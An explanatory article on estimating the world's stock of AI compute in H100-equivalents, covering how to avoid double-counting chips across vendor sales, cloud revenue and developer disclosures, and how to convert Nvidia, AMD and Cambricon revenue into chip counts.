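# Estimating total AI compute from declared sales and unrecorded private compute

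## What the total counts, and how to avoid counting a chip twice

AI compute is the computing capacity used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Almost all of it comes from AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel, mainly the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Nvidia sells the most AI chips, which it calls graphics processing units (GPUs). Its H100, part of the Hopper generation, went on sale in late 2022, and the Blackwell generation followed about two years later. Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU), Amazon the Trainium and AMD the Instinct series. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend and Cambricon the Siyuan.

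Nobody keeps a public register of these chips. Chip sales are private transactions, and listed companies have to tell investors how much revenue they received, but not how many chips they sold. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it receives. AMD reports AI chips and ordinary server processors in one segment. Nvidia has disclosed the most. It said in late 2025 that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China, but it does not publish such figures regularly.

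The world total is therefore an estimate. The most detailed open one comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and is based on company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100s' worth of capacity. Such estimates can change substantially. Epoch AI had inferred from the size of Amazon's data centres that about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips existed, but two months later it cut that estimate by more than 40% after Amazon gave a figure of 1.4 million.

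### From the designer to the user

Several companies handle a chip before a model runs on it. Nvidia designs a GPU, pays a foundry to manufacture it, and often sells it to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds it into a machine for the final buyer. That buyer is most often a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and internet companies: Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Nvidia attributes roughly half of its data-centre revenue to this group, according to Epoch AI's analysis of its earnings statements. Neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, buy much of the rest. Carmakers, national laboratories and ordinary businesses also buy chips.

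Some buyers are self-hosted, meaning they run the chips for their own purposes. Others rent their chips to tenants, who include some of the world's heaviest users. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models), own almost none of the chips they use.

At the Stargate Abilene data-centre campus in Texas, these roles belong to different companies. According to Epoch AI, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle is reportedly buying all of the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses it. The compute at Abilene can reasonably be attributed to either Oracle or OpenAI, but adding Oracle's figure from a list of owners to OpenAI's figure from a list of users counts the same chips twice.

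### The unit: H100-equivalents

Counting chips one for one would not tell anybody much, because they differ too widely in power. The usual remedy is to express every chip as a multiple of the Nvidia H100. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one H100 on paper, and the total for a fleet is:

H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × dense 8-bit peak rate ÷ 1,979 trillion operations a second)

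The 1,979 trillion is the H100's own rate. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip multiplies, and Epoch AI chose that length because developers now widely use it to train and run models. For a chip that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate. "Dense" means the rate leaves out the doubling that vendors claim for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

Two fleets with the same number of chips can differ nearly tenfold in capacity. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e, and a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system about 2.5. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion operations a second, or about 0.66 H100e, so Amazon's 1.4 million chips count as roughly 0.9 million H100e. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is worth about 0.26 H100e in Epoch AI's estimate. These conversions use advertised rates, and real chips fall short of those rates by varying proportions.

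### Sold, installed, in use, and computation performed

People quote at least four different quantities as "the world's AI compute", and the gaps between them are large.

Chips sold is the cumulative number that vendors have delivered and booked as revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker that has not yet begun to assemble the chip into a server. The figure excludes hardware that Nvidia has made but not delivered. Nvidia's inventory was $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of a recent quarter's sales.

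Installed chips are those in a data centre with power and network connections, ready for work. Nobody reports this number for the world, so Epoch AI estimates it from the total sold by an earlier date. If chips take three months to go from delivery to operation, the installed stock at the end of 2025 equalled the total sold three months earlier, about 16 million H100e. If they take six months, it was about 12 million. Adding three months to the assumed delay therefore lowers the estimate by about 25%. The difference is this large because the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024.

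Chips in use are the installed chips that are running a job at a given moment. A cloud company may have machines it hasn't rented out, and a developer may leave a cluster idle between experiments. "Used by" often means something else. When Epoch AI (2026) estimates the compute that OpenAI or Anthropic uses, it means all the capacity available to each company, including idle chips.

Computation performed is the number of operations carried out over a period, typically a year, while the other quantities are stocks that one could in principle count on a single day. An H100 running at its full rated speed for a year, about 31.5 million seconds, would perform some 6.2 × 10²² operations, and 16 million of them would perform about 10³⁰. The true figure is well below this ceiling, since some chips sit idle and busy ones do not sustain their peak rate. Estimating how much training the world could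 have done last year therefore requires an estimate of computation performed. A stock figure gives only the ceiling, and even that assumes the stock stayed constant, when in fact it changes during the year.

### Why cloud revenue does not add chips

Suppose Nvidia sells a GPU to CoreWeave, which rents it to an AI developer. Nvidia records the sale price once, CoreWeave records rent every month, and the developer may include the GPU in the capacity it reports to investors. These figures can all be accurate, but adding up the compute behind each one would count the same GPU more than once.

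Cloud revenue comes from chips already counted in the vendors' sales, so adding it to the total would count those chips twice. It can still be used to check chip estimates, as Epoch AI does for CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimated from the company's disclosures of GPU numbers and electric power that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 GPUs at the end of 2025. At assumed rents of $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell, with 80% of the available hours earning revenue, the growing fleet should have brought in about $4.9 billion over the year. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The close match supports the estimate, but the rents and the 80% are assumptions, and other combinations would fit too. Converting the $5.1 billion into chips and adding them to Nvidia's sales would have overstated the world total by a few hundred thousand GPUs.

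The sales figures also already include the computing capacity that developers disclose. OpenAI gave its capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts to about 1.74 million H100e. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. Both numbers describe the same rented chips, which were counted when they were sold. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 says that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

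Epoch AI puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at somewhat under 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding that to the 20 million sold would double-count chips and inflate the world total by up to a fifth.

Nvidia's sales already include the chips that companies buy and run in their own buildings. These chips never show up in a cloud company's revenue, but adding an allowance for "private" compute would count them twice. The sales total doesn't identify their owners. Epoch AI assigns most Nvidia capacity to the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave, which leaves roughly a quarter whose owners it cannot break down. Private clusters of Nvidia chips belong in that quarter. A private cluster would add to the world total only if its chips came from a designer that the count leaves out.

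Diverted chips, which someone buys legally and then moves to another buyer in breach of export controls, work the same way. If a server that Nvidia sold to a company in Singapore ends up in Shenzhen, it has a new owner but the world total is unchanged. Epoch AI therefore shows its estimate of chips smuggled into China as a separate category of owner, which is off by default in its charts. It assumes that most of these chips came through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so any chips added to China's holdings should be subtracted from another owner's.

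### Revenue lines that mix sales and rent

The rule so far is to count chip sales and ignore rental payments. But company accounts do not always separate the two, and lately they have done so less often.

Nvidia rents back chips that it has sold. According to Liberal.gr's *H Nvidia διπλασίασε τις προβλέψεις για επενδύσεις στο cloud* (November 2025), which relays a report by The Information, Nvidia had committed to spend $26 billion over six years on renting servers from cloud companies, enough to rent several hundred thousand of its own GPUs. These companies include CoreWeave, Oracle, Amazon and Lambda, from which Nvidia had agreed to rent 10,000 chips. Most of the capacity under Nvidia's DGX Cloud service now goes to its internal work. A rented-back chip appears in Nvidia's sales, the cloud company's revenue and Nvidia's spending, and if Nvidia sublets it, in Nvidia's revenue a second time.

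Nvidia's revenue from software and cloud services has been small. Epoch AI notes that it came to about $2 billion in 2024, against about $100 billion for the whole line that the company calls "Compute", and assumes that hardware makes up 95–99% of that line. The share may not stay so small. In July 2026 Nvidia introduced an arrangement under which it sells chips to a cloud company and also takes part of the rent. Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale*, which carries the company's announcement, names Sharon AI as one of the first partners, with up to 40,000 GPUs. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia’s Blowout Q2* reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors, "We get paid twice." She expects the rent to reach billions of dollars. An estimator who divides Nvidia's revenue by the price of a chip has to subtract the rent first, or the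 estimate will include more chips than Nvidia sold.

Google Cloud's revenue used to come from rent and services, so a chip count could leave it out. It now includes hardware sales. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that sales of complete TPU systems contributed to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026. Adding these sales to a total that includes Broadcom's would count the same chips twice, because Google obtains its TPUs from Broadcom, which has already recorded their sale.

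### The ledger

With the duplicates out of the way, the installed stock follows from a short sum, with every term in H100e:

installed stock = chips in declared sales + in-house chips not captured there + chips from designers not covered + consumer chips used for AI − chips retired − chips not yet installed

Declared sales are the revenue or unit figures that vendors publish for the chips they deliver. They exclude the rent that cloud companies earn on those chips. Declared sales are the natural starting point for Nvidia and AMD.

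In-house chips, which a company designs mainly for its own data centres, need more care because some of them, mainly TPUs, also appear in another company's sales. Epoch AI counts TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and Trainium chips mainly from the number Amazon gave out. Either method works as long as the estimate uses only one for each family of chips. The risk of double counting has grown since Anthropic began ordering TPUs for itself, with Broadcom reporting $21 billion of such orders. Those chips will appear in both Broadcom's sales and Anthropic's holdings, and an estimator who still thinks of every TPU as Google's could easily count them twice.

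The count leaves out some chip designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the omitted designers together probably make up less than 10% of the world's capacity, but says its research on most of them has been shallow. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

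Consumer chips are mostly gaming GPUs. People use some of them for small AI jobs, and only those belong in the total. Epoch AI leaves out all consumer chips. This is unlikely to change the total much, because close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data centres.

The two subtractions convert total deliveries into the stock of working machines. Epoch AI notes that it makes neither in its headline figure of 20 million H100e, which is the total delivered by the chip designers it follows. The figure overstates the installed stock by including machines still waiting for power, and understates it slightly by leaving out other designers' chips.

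The formula has no separate terms for self-hosted, rented or diverted chips. These categories describe what happens to a chip after it is sold, and by then it is already recorded in the ledger.

### A toy ledger

Suppose the world has very few chips, each equal to one H100. A neocloud buys 1,000 chips from a vendor and leases them to a larger cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer. (Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers.) Another company buys 200 chips from the same vendor and runs them in its own building. An internet company designs and builds 100 chips for itself and sells none.

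| Record | Chips it appears to show | Chips to enter in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's sales | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Revenue of the larger cloud company | 1,000 | 0 |
| Developer's disclosure | 1,000 | 0 |
| Survey of private clusters | 200 | 0 |
| In-house chips | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 3,500 | 1,300 |

The correct total is 1,300 chips. Summing the records gives 3,500, because the neocloud's 1,000 chips are counted three times and the 200 self-hosted chips twice. The neocloud also reports revenue from its lease, so an estimator who also added up the revenue of all cloud companies would count those 1,000 chips a fourth time and get 4,500.

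Using only one record gives a total that is too low. Cloud revenue gives 1,000 chips, which leaves out every chip that nobody rents. The vendor's sales give 1,200, which leaves out the in-house chips.

If the owner of the private cluster secretly ships 50 of its chips abroad, the total is still 1,300 and only the national shares change. If 100 of the neocloud's chips are waiting for a power connection and the internet company has scrapped 20 of its own, the installed stock is 1,180. The ledger doesn't show how many of those chips are in use at a given time or how many operations they perform in a year.

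### Which count for which question

Ownership is the figure to use for questions about control, such as which companies could cut off a customer or which country's laws apply to the hardware's owner. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It counts rented capacity as the cloud company's, so OpenAI hardly appears. Epoch AI assigns owners informally, without a legal test, and outside investors own part of some of the largest data centres. An owner's nationality also doesn't show where the chips are, since American companies build abroad and Chinese companies rent machines outside China.

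For questions about the frontier of AI, it is more useful to rank companies by the compute they use than by the compute they own, and the two rankings differ a good deal. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, probably had slightly under half of that, because Google rents out much of its capacity and uses more of it for search, advertising and other products. OpenAI owned almost no AI compute but used 10–15% of what was running worldwide.

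A list of users can also count the same chips twice. SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk's xAI became after merging with SpaceX, owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with capacity of about 300,000 H100e, and has agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. SpaceXAI is also a frontier developer, so the list could count the data centre under both companies. Epoch AI avoids this by leaving out any compute that a developer's parent company rents to others.

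Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers, and the capacity they use for this is harder to classify. Anthropic pays for that capacity and books all of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent capacity at Microsoft and booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so it counts the capacity for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. It estimates that this choice changes a developer's figure by 10–25%. The approach is reasonable, but it means the two companies' totals are not quite comparable.

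The world total is best counted at the point of sale, because a chip's designer sells it new only once, however many tenants and subtenants use it. Nvidia, the largest designer, reports its sales every quarter. According to Observer, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. That is a dollar amount rather than a count of chips, and it includes network equipment.

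## Turning declared chip revenue into numbers of chips

To turn a figure like $107.6 billion into a number of chips, an estimator takes out everything that isn't AI hardware, splits the rest among the chip models on sale, and divides each part by that model's average price. For one chip model in one quarter:

number of chips = AI revenue × hardware share × the model's share of sales ÷ average price per chip

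This method works for companies that sell their chips openly, mainly Nvidia, AMD and Cambricon. At best, their accounts provide only the revenue. The other inputs come from executives' remarks, analysts' estimates and press reports.

Epoch AI has published the inputs of its Nvidia model, so readers can check the whole calculation. Nvidia has long divided its data-centre revenue into Compute and Networking. Epoch AI leaves out Networking, which covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips. It deducts 1–5% from Compute for software and cloud services, then splits the remainder by chip model, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. Prices are the hardest input to find, because Nvidia has probably not published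 a list price for a flagship AI product since the A100 server of 2020.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | $115.2 billion | $102.2 billion |
| 2026 (to January 2026) | $193.7 billion | $162.4 billion |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, the notes its finance chief publishes with the results. The earlier figures come from Epoch AI. Its compute figure for fiscal 2023 is an estimate because Nvidia gave no explicit split that year.

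### A worked year

Take fiscal 2025, for which Epoch AI uses a compute revenue of $102.3 billion. (The small difference from Nvidia's own table doesn't matter here.) If 97% of that was hardware, Nvidia sold $99.2 billion of it. Hopper chips, meaning the H100 and its successor the H200, made up about 80%, or $79.4 billion. At an average of $28,200 each:

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million Hoppers

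The $28,200 is roughly the geometric mean of the range that Epoch AI considers plausible for 2024, $25,000 to $32,000. The same revenue corresponds to 3.2 million Hoppers at $25,000 a chip and 2.5 million at $32,000, a difference of about 700,000 chips. Raising the hardware share from 95% to 99% adds only about 115,000.

The 80% is a round number and is probably a little high for this year. The H20, a much weaker Hopper variant that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, accounted for about 13% of revenue, and Blackwell accounted for $11 billion in the last quarter. Subtracting both from the $99.2 billion leaves about $75 billion, or 2.7 million Hoppers. Epoch AI's table of quarterly shipments also adds up to 2.7 million for calendar year 2024, which differs from the fiscal year by one month at each end.

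Converted the same way, about $13 billion of H20 revenue at $12,200 a chip comes to 1.1 million H20s, close to the 1 million that analysts gave Reuters for 2024. Including some 300,000 Blackwells, Nvidia sold around 4 million AI chips in the year. The H20s were about a quarter of these chips but only about 5% of their capacity, since Epoch AI rates an H20 at 0.15 H100e. An estimate that applied one average price and one average performance to everything Nvidia sold would not show this difference.

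### What a chip costs

The formula should use Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU shipped as the price. This isn't quite the same as the price of a GPU, because Nvidia sells some GPUs in complete servers, and its compute revenue also includes the processors, boards and casings in those servers.

Epoch AI collected H100 prices that differ by a factor of two. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in May 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts generally put the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia had cut the price to $20,000–23,000 by September 2024. Public listings for complete servers stayed at around $35,000 per GPU throughout this period.

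Epoch AI's price range for 2024 is higher than the prices reported late that year. Epoch AI raised the range partly to allow for server revenue and partly to fit the sales figures that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave in October 2025. The H200 also raises the average price. It has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. The extra memory adds perhaps $1,000 to the cost of making the chip, and perhaps $4,000 to its price if Nvidia earns its usual margin of about 75% on that memory. Nvidia has never disclosed how many of its Hoppers were H200s.

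| Chip | Epoch AI's price range |
|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H800 (an H100 variant for China) | $25,000–35,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| Blackwell B200, in GB200 systems | $33,000–42,000 |
| Blackwell B300, in GB300 systems | $38,000–49,000 |

Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because most customers buy the chips in racks of 72, called NVL72. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. The bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. But Nvidia reports part of the rack's price as networking revenue, which doesn't belong in the calculation. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that Epoch AI looked at, which gives a rough ceiling for that part. Subtracting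 18% from SemiAnalysis's per-GPU figures leaves $36,000–40,000. Epoch AI settles on $35,000–40,000, then widens the range by $2,000 at each end, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

Epoch AI also estimated prices from production costs. A B200 costs Nvidia around $6,400 to make, which at a gross margin of 75–80% implies a price of $25,000–32,000. Epoch AI sensibly gives this method less weight, since nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on a particular chip. The method is more useful for estimating the price difference between two chips. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200. At $15 a gigabyte and a 75% margin, that adds $6,000 to the price, close to the 15% premium in HSBC's estimates for the two racks.

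### Which way the errors run

Dividing compute revenue by the price of a bare GPU overstates the number of GPUs, because some of that revenue comes from other server parts, such as processors and casings. A complete H100 server costs about 38% more than the eight GPUs inside it, but the effect on the total count is much smaller because Dell, Supermicro and others, rather than Nvidia, assemble most servers. According to a 2023 estimate that Epoch AI cites, servers that Nvidia packages itself made up about 20% of its data-centre revenue, so parts other than GPUs accounted for less than 10% of that revenue.

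Using published prices undercounts chips when buyers get bulk discounts. SemiAnalysis estimates that by 2025 a hyperscaler paid $190,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server, or less than $24,000 per GPU. Dividing the hyperscalers' spending by the publicly listed price of $35,000 would miss about a third of their chips. Because the largest customers pay the lowest prices, an average of prices from press reports is likely to be too high if it isn't weighted by volume.

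Epoch AI's model leaves out the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU from early 2023, so it counts L40 revenue as Hopper revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023. If that was right, the model includes 65,000–100,000 too many Hoppers for that year, out of a total of about 890,000. Its count of all chips would probably be too low, because L40s are presumably cheaper than Hoppers.

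Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January and runs about 11 months ahead of the calendar year, so fiscal 2025 is mostly 2024. Mistaking it for calendar 2025 would put revenue at $102 billion instead of about $162 billion. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. When sales are growing, this assigns slightly too many chips to the early part of the quarter and overstates the total at the end of December. The error is small. If the rate of shipments rises by 20% over the quarter that ends in January, about 2% of that quarter's chips are assigned to the wrong year. For a chip that Nvidia is phasing out, the method understates the December total instead.

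A wrong guess about the mix of models can cause opposite errors in the estimated number of chips and the estimated compute. In 2025, $1 billion bought about 39,000 Hoppers or 27,000 B200s, and those B200s provided about as much compute as 68,000 H100s (68,000 H100e). If an estimator assigns $1 billion of B200 revenue to Hoppers, the estimate will be about 12,000 chips too high and 29,000 H100e too low.

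### The October 2025 test

The best available test of the method is Huang's statement, the source of the 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells mentioned earlier. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.)

| Shipped through October 2025, excluding China | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
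| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

This is a good result for a method that starts from revenue and press reports. The model's total number of chips is almost exactly right, but its total in H100e is about 7% too low because it includes too few of the more powerful chips.

However, the Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement. The model is therefore not independent of the figure it is tested against. The model does worse on the Blackwell count, which is a fairer test. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each quarter's shipments, and the upper ends of the Blackwell intervals add up to only 2.97 million, so Nvidia's figure is just outside the range that Epoch AI considered likely. Rounding doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI's 2.54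 million would have appeared on Huang's slide as about 5 million, and the chief executive of a listed company is more likely to round a sales figure down than up.

One possible explanation from Epoch AI is that it assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, which would make its estimate too high for Hopper and too low for Blackwell. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $9 billion, which would buy about 230,000 Blackwells at the model's average price of around $39,000. That is half of the Blackwell shortfall. One reason to doubt this explanation is that Nvidia's executives were fairly specific in 2025 about how revenue was split between the two generations.

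Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high. With the $9 billion moved across, an average price of about $36,000 would give 3 million Blackwells, and that price is well within the range of the evidence. Epoch AI uses the prices and performance of GB200 and GB300 systems throughout, but the standalone B200 and B300 cost slightly less, and the B100 less still. If customers bought more of these cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumes, the average price would be lower. Nvidia would then have shipped more chips than the model shows, but with slightly less computing power per chip, so the shortfall in H100e would be smaller than the shortfall in chips. Epoch AI leaves the question open, and the public evidence probably can't settle it.

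Huang also gave a dollar figure, which fits the model less well. He said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share and got about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that is about 5 million Hoppers, and the gap between 5 million and 4 million is too large to be rounding.

Several things could account for the missing $26 billion, but most of them look too small. Epoch AI's figure includes L40 sales and Huang's doesn't, but those sales are unlikely to have come close to $20 billion. Software and cloud services may have earned more than Epoch AI assumes, though each additional percentage point reduces the gap by only about $1.3 billion. Server parts could explain several billion, but Huang's total should arguably include them too. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the older A100 or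 to Blackwell. Finally, $100 billion is a round number, and the actual figure could be much higher.

The dispute matters less for counting chips, because the formula only needs the divisor that turns Epoch AI's revenue into the right number of chips, whatever customers paid. If 4 million is correct, that divisor is $126 billion ÷ 4 million, or $31,500, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range for 2024 and above its range for 2025. If the real number was 4.4 million and Huang rounded it down, the divisor falls to about $28,600. Dividing the $126 billion by Huang's $25,000 price would combine inconsistent figures and overcount Hoppers by about a million.

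### Nvidia's accounts in 2026

There has been no comparable unit disclosure since, and the accounts have become harder to use. Since the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia has divided data-centre revenue by type of customer, with one line for hyperscalers ("Hyperscale") and another for AI clouds, industry and other businesses ("ACIE"). Neither line separates chips from network equipment. The data-centre total is still comparable with earlier years. Our World in Data (2026) matched the eight quarters for which both presentations exist and found that the rest of Nvidia's business had moved into a single new category.

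The old split between compute and networking revenue was still available for that first quarter. Public TV, an Indian news outlet, reported $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. If 97% of the compute revenue was from hardware and all of that came from B300s at $38,000–49,000 each, Nvidia sold 1.2–1.5 million GPUs in three months. The only unit figure from the period is far too vague to check this estimate. CIO Dive reported that Nvidia's finance chief spoke of customers deploying "hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs".

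Without the old split, an estimator has to guess compute's share of data-centre revenue. That share fell from 89% in fiscal 2025 to 84% in fiscal 2026 and 80% in the quarter to April 2026, as customers bought more of the equipment that links GPUs into racks. At a share of 80%, the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026 includes about $86 billion of compute revenue. An estimator still using 89% would get $96 billion and overestimate the number of chips by about a tenth.

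Nvidia also began production shipments of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in that quarter, but gave its sales in dollars, not units. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the Rubin platform earned nearly $20 billion that quarter. At GB300 system prices, that would be 410,000–530,000 GPUs. The real number is probably lower, because a newer chip is likely to cost more and "platform" revenue may well include processors and network equipment.

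Other changes will affect the calculation over the next year. Nvidia reports strong demand for its Vera CPU, which it now also sells on its own, and expects its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. Epoch AI's description of Compute includes CPUs, so their sales will inflate the GPU count unless the estimator subtracts them. Nvidia also plans new prices for fiscal 2028 to recover higher component costs, which it has been absorbing on existing orders. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia has not said how large the changes will be or which products they will affect. If prices rise and the estimator still uses the old ones, the estimate will include too many chips. The quarter ending in January 2027 will also have an extra week, which will account for part of its revenue growth.

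### AMD: guessing the revenue as well

AMD's accounts combine revenue from Instinct chips and EPYC server processors, so the estimator has to guess Instinct's share before splitting it by model.

AMD said that its Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that sales of its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI uses these two figures to interpolate Instinct revenue for each quarter. It estimates that Instinct's share of AMD's data-centre revenue rose from about 30% in the first quarter of 2024 to about 47% in the fourth, which adds up to $5 billion for the year.

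For 2025, Epoch AI had no such total to work from. In the second quarter, AMD took an $800 million charge on chips designed for China because of American export controls, and demand for the new MI325X was weak. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up 25–40% of that quarter's $3.24 billion in data center revenue, or $0.8–1.3 billion. It puts the price of an MI325X at $10,000–20,000, with the low end reflecting discounts to hyperscalers. If all the Instinct revenue came from the MI325X, AMD sold between 40,000 and 130,000 chips that quarter.

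Epoch AI estimates the number of chips with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times to show how much the results vary. The central estimate for the quarter is about 77,000 GPUs of all models, and the quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to about 480,000.

A simulation can't correct a wrong guess about the mix, however, and one of Epoch AI's guesses looks doubtful. AMD designed the MI300A chip more for scientific computing than for AI, and the El Capitan supercomputer in California took 44,500 of them. According to Epoch AI's notes, AMD delivered most of these in the second and third quarters of 2024, and sales of the chip fell afterwards. But Epoch AI's table lists 110,000 MI300As for the year, nearly half of them in the last quarter. Other customers may have bought some, but if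 the estimate is wrong, AMD's accounts wouldn't reveal it. Correcting such a mistake would hardly change the world total, because the money involved is only around $700 million and each chip counts for about one H100e. AMD's total would fall noticeably, since the MI300A makes up about a fifth of its 2024 capacity in Epoch AI's figures.

### Cambricon: published units

Unlike Nvidia and AMD, Cambricon publishes how many chips it makes and sells. Its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 chips produced and 117,436 sold. These totals cover all its products, including small chips for edge computing (devices outside data centres), so the only remaining step is to subtract the edge chips.

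Epoch AI does this from revenue, in a few steps:

1. The report says that unit sales grew by 201.57% in 2025, so Cambricon sold about 38,900 chips in 2024. Production grew by 409.84%, so it made about 25,000 in 2024.
2. Epoch AI takes the 25,000 to be Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. That leaves about 13,900 edge chips sold in 2024.
3. Edge chips earned 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 470 yuan each (roughly $65).
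4. In 2025 they earned 3.39 million yuan. At the same price that is about 7,200 chips, which leaves 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

The second step is questionable because it assumes that every chip Cambricon made in 2024 was a Siyuan 590 and was sold. Independent estimates of 25,000–26,000 units support the result, however, and so does the revenue share of Cambricon's largest customer, which most observers take to be ByteDance. That customer accounted for 79% of revenue in 2024, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, or 80% of 25,000. The assumption barely matters for 2025. Cambricon can't have sold more than 117,436 Siyuan 590s that year, and the figure would still be about 103,000 if there were twice as many edge chips as Epoch AI thinks, which is a narrower range than for any Nvidia or AMD estimate.

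Dividing revenue by a known number of chips gives the average price per chip. Cambricon's data-centre business earned 6.48 billion yuan in 2025, or about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per Siyuan 590, a price 26% higher than the year before. Epoch AI attributes the increase to ByteDance getting a steep discount in 2024, when it was almost the only buyer, and to Cambricon finding more customers in 2025 after the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20 to China.

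Cambricon is therefore a small test of estimating chip counts from reported prices. In September 2025, press reports put the market price of a Siyuan 590 at 60,000–80,000 yuan. Dividing the year's revenue by those prices gives 81,000–108,000 chips, which is 2% to 27% too low. We would expect an undercount if large customers pay less than the market price.

The quantities are tiny by Nvidia's standards, as 110,000 Siyuan 590s amount to about 29,000 H100e, but they may grow. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and newer 690s. The rest would be less advanced, so counting all 500,000 as Siyuan 590s would overstate the capacity Cambricon plans to add.

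## Estimating chips that companies build for their own use

Dividing revenue by price doesn't work for a chip that its designer never sells. Amazon has so far only rented out its Trainium chips. According to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026), Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, intends to start selling them to other companies in late 2027, but Amazon hasn't published a price. Rental income is a poor substitute for sales revenue because a chip earns rent for five or six years, so one year's rent comes from chips that Amazon installed over several years.

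Estimators need evidence other than declared chip sales, and it differs by company. Google buys its TPUs through a supplier that reports revenue. Amazon's data centres are visible in satellite images, and Amazon has disclosed a chip count once. Huawei does sell its Ascend chips but publishes no sales figures for them, so estimates of its output come from outside analysts.

### Google's TPU: starting from Broadcom's revenue

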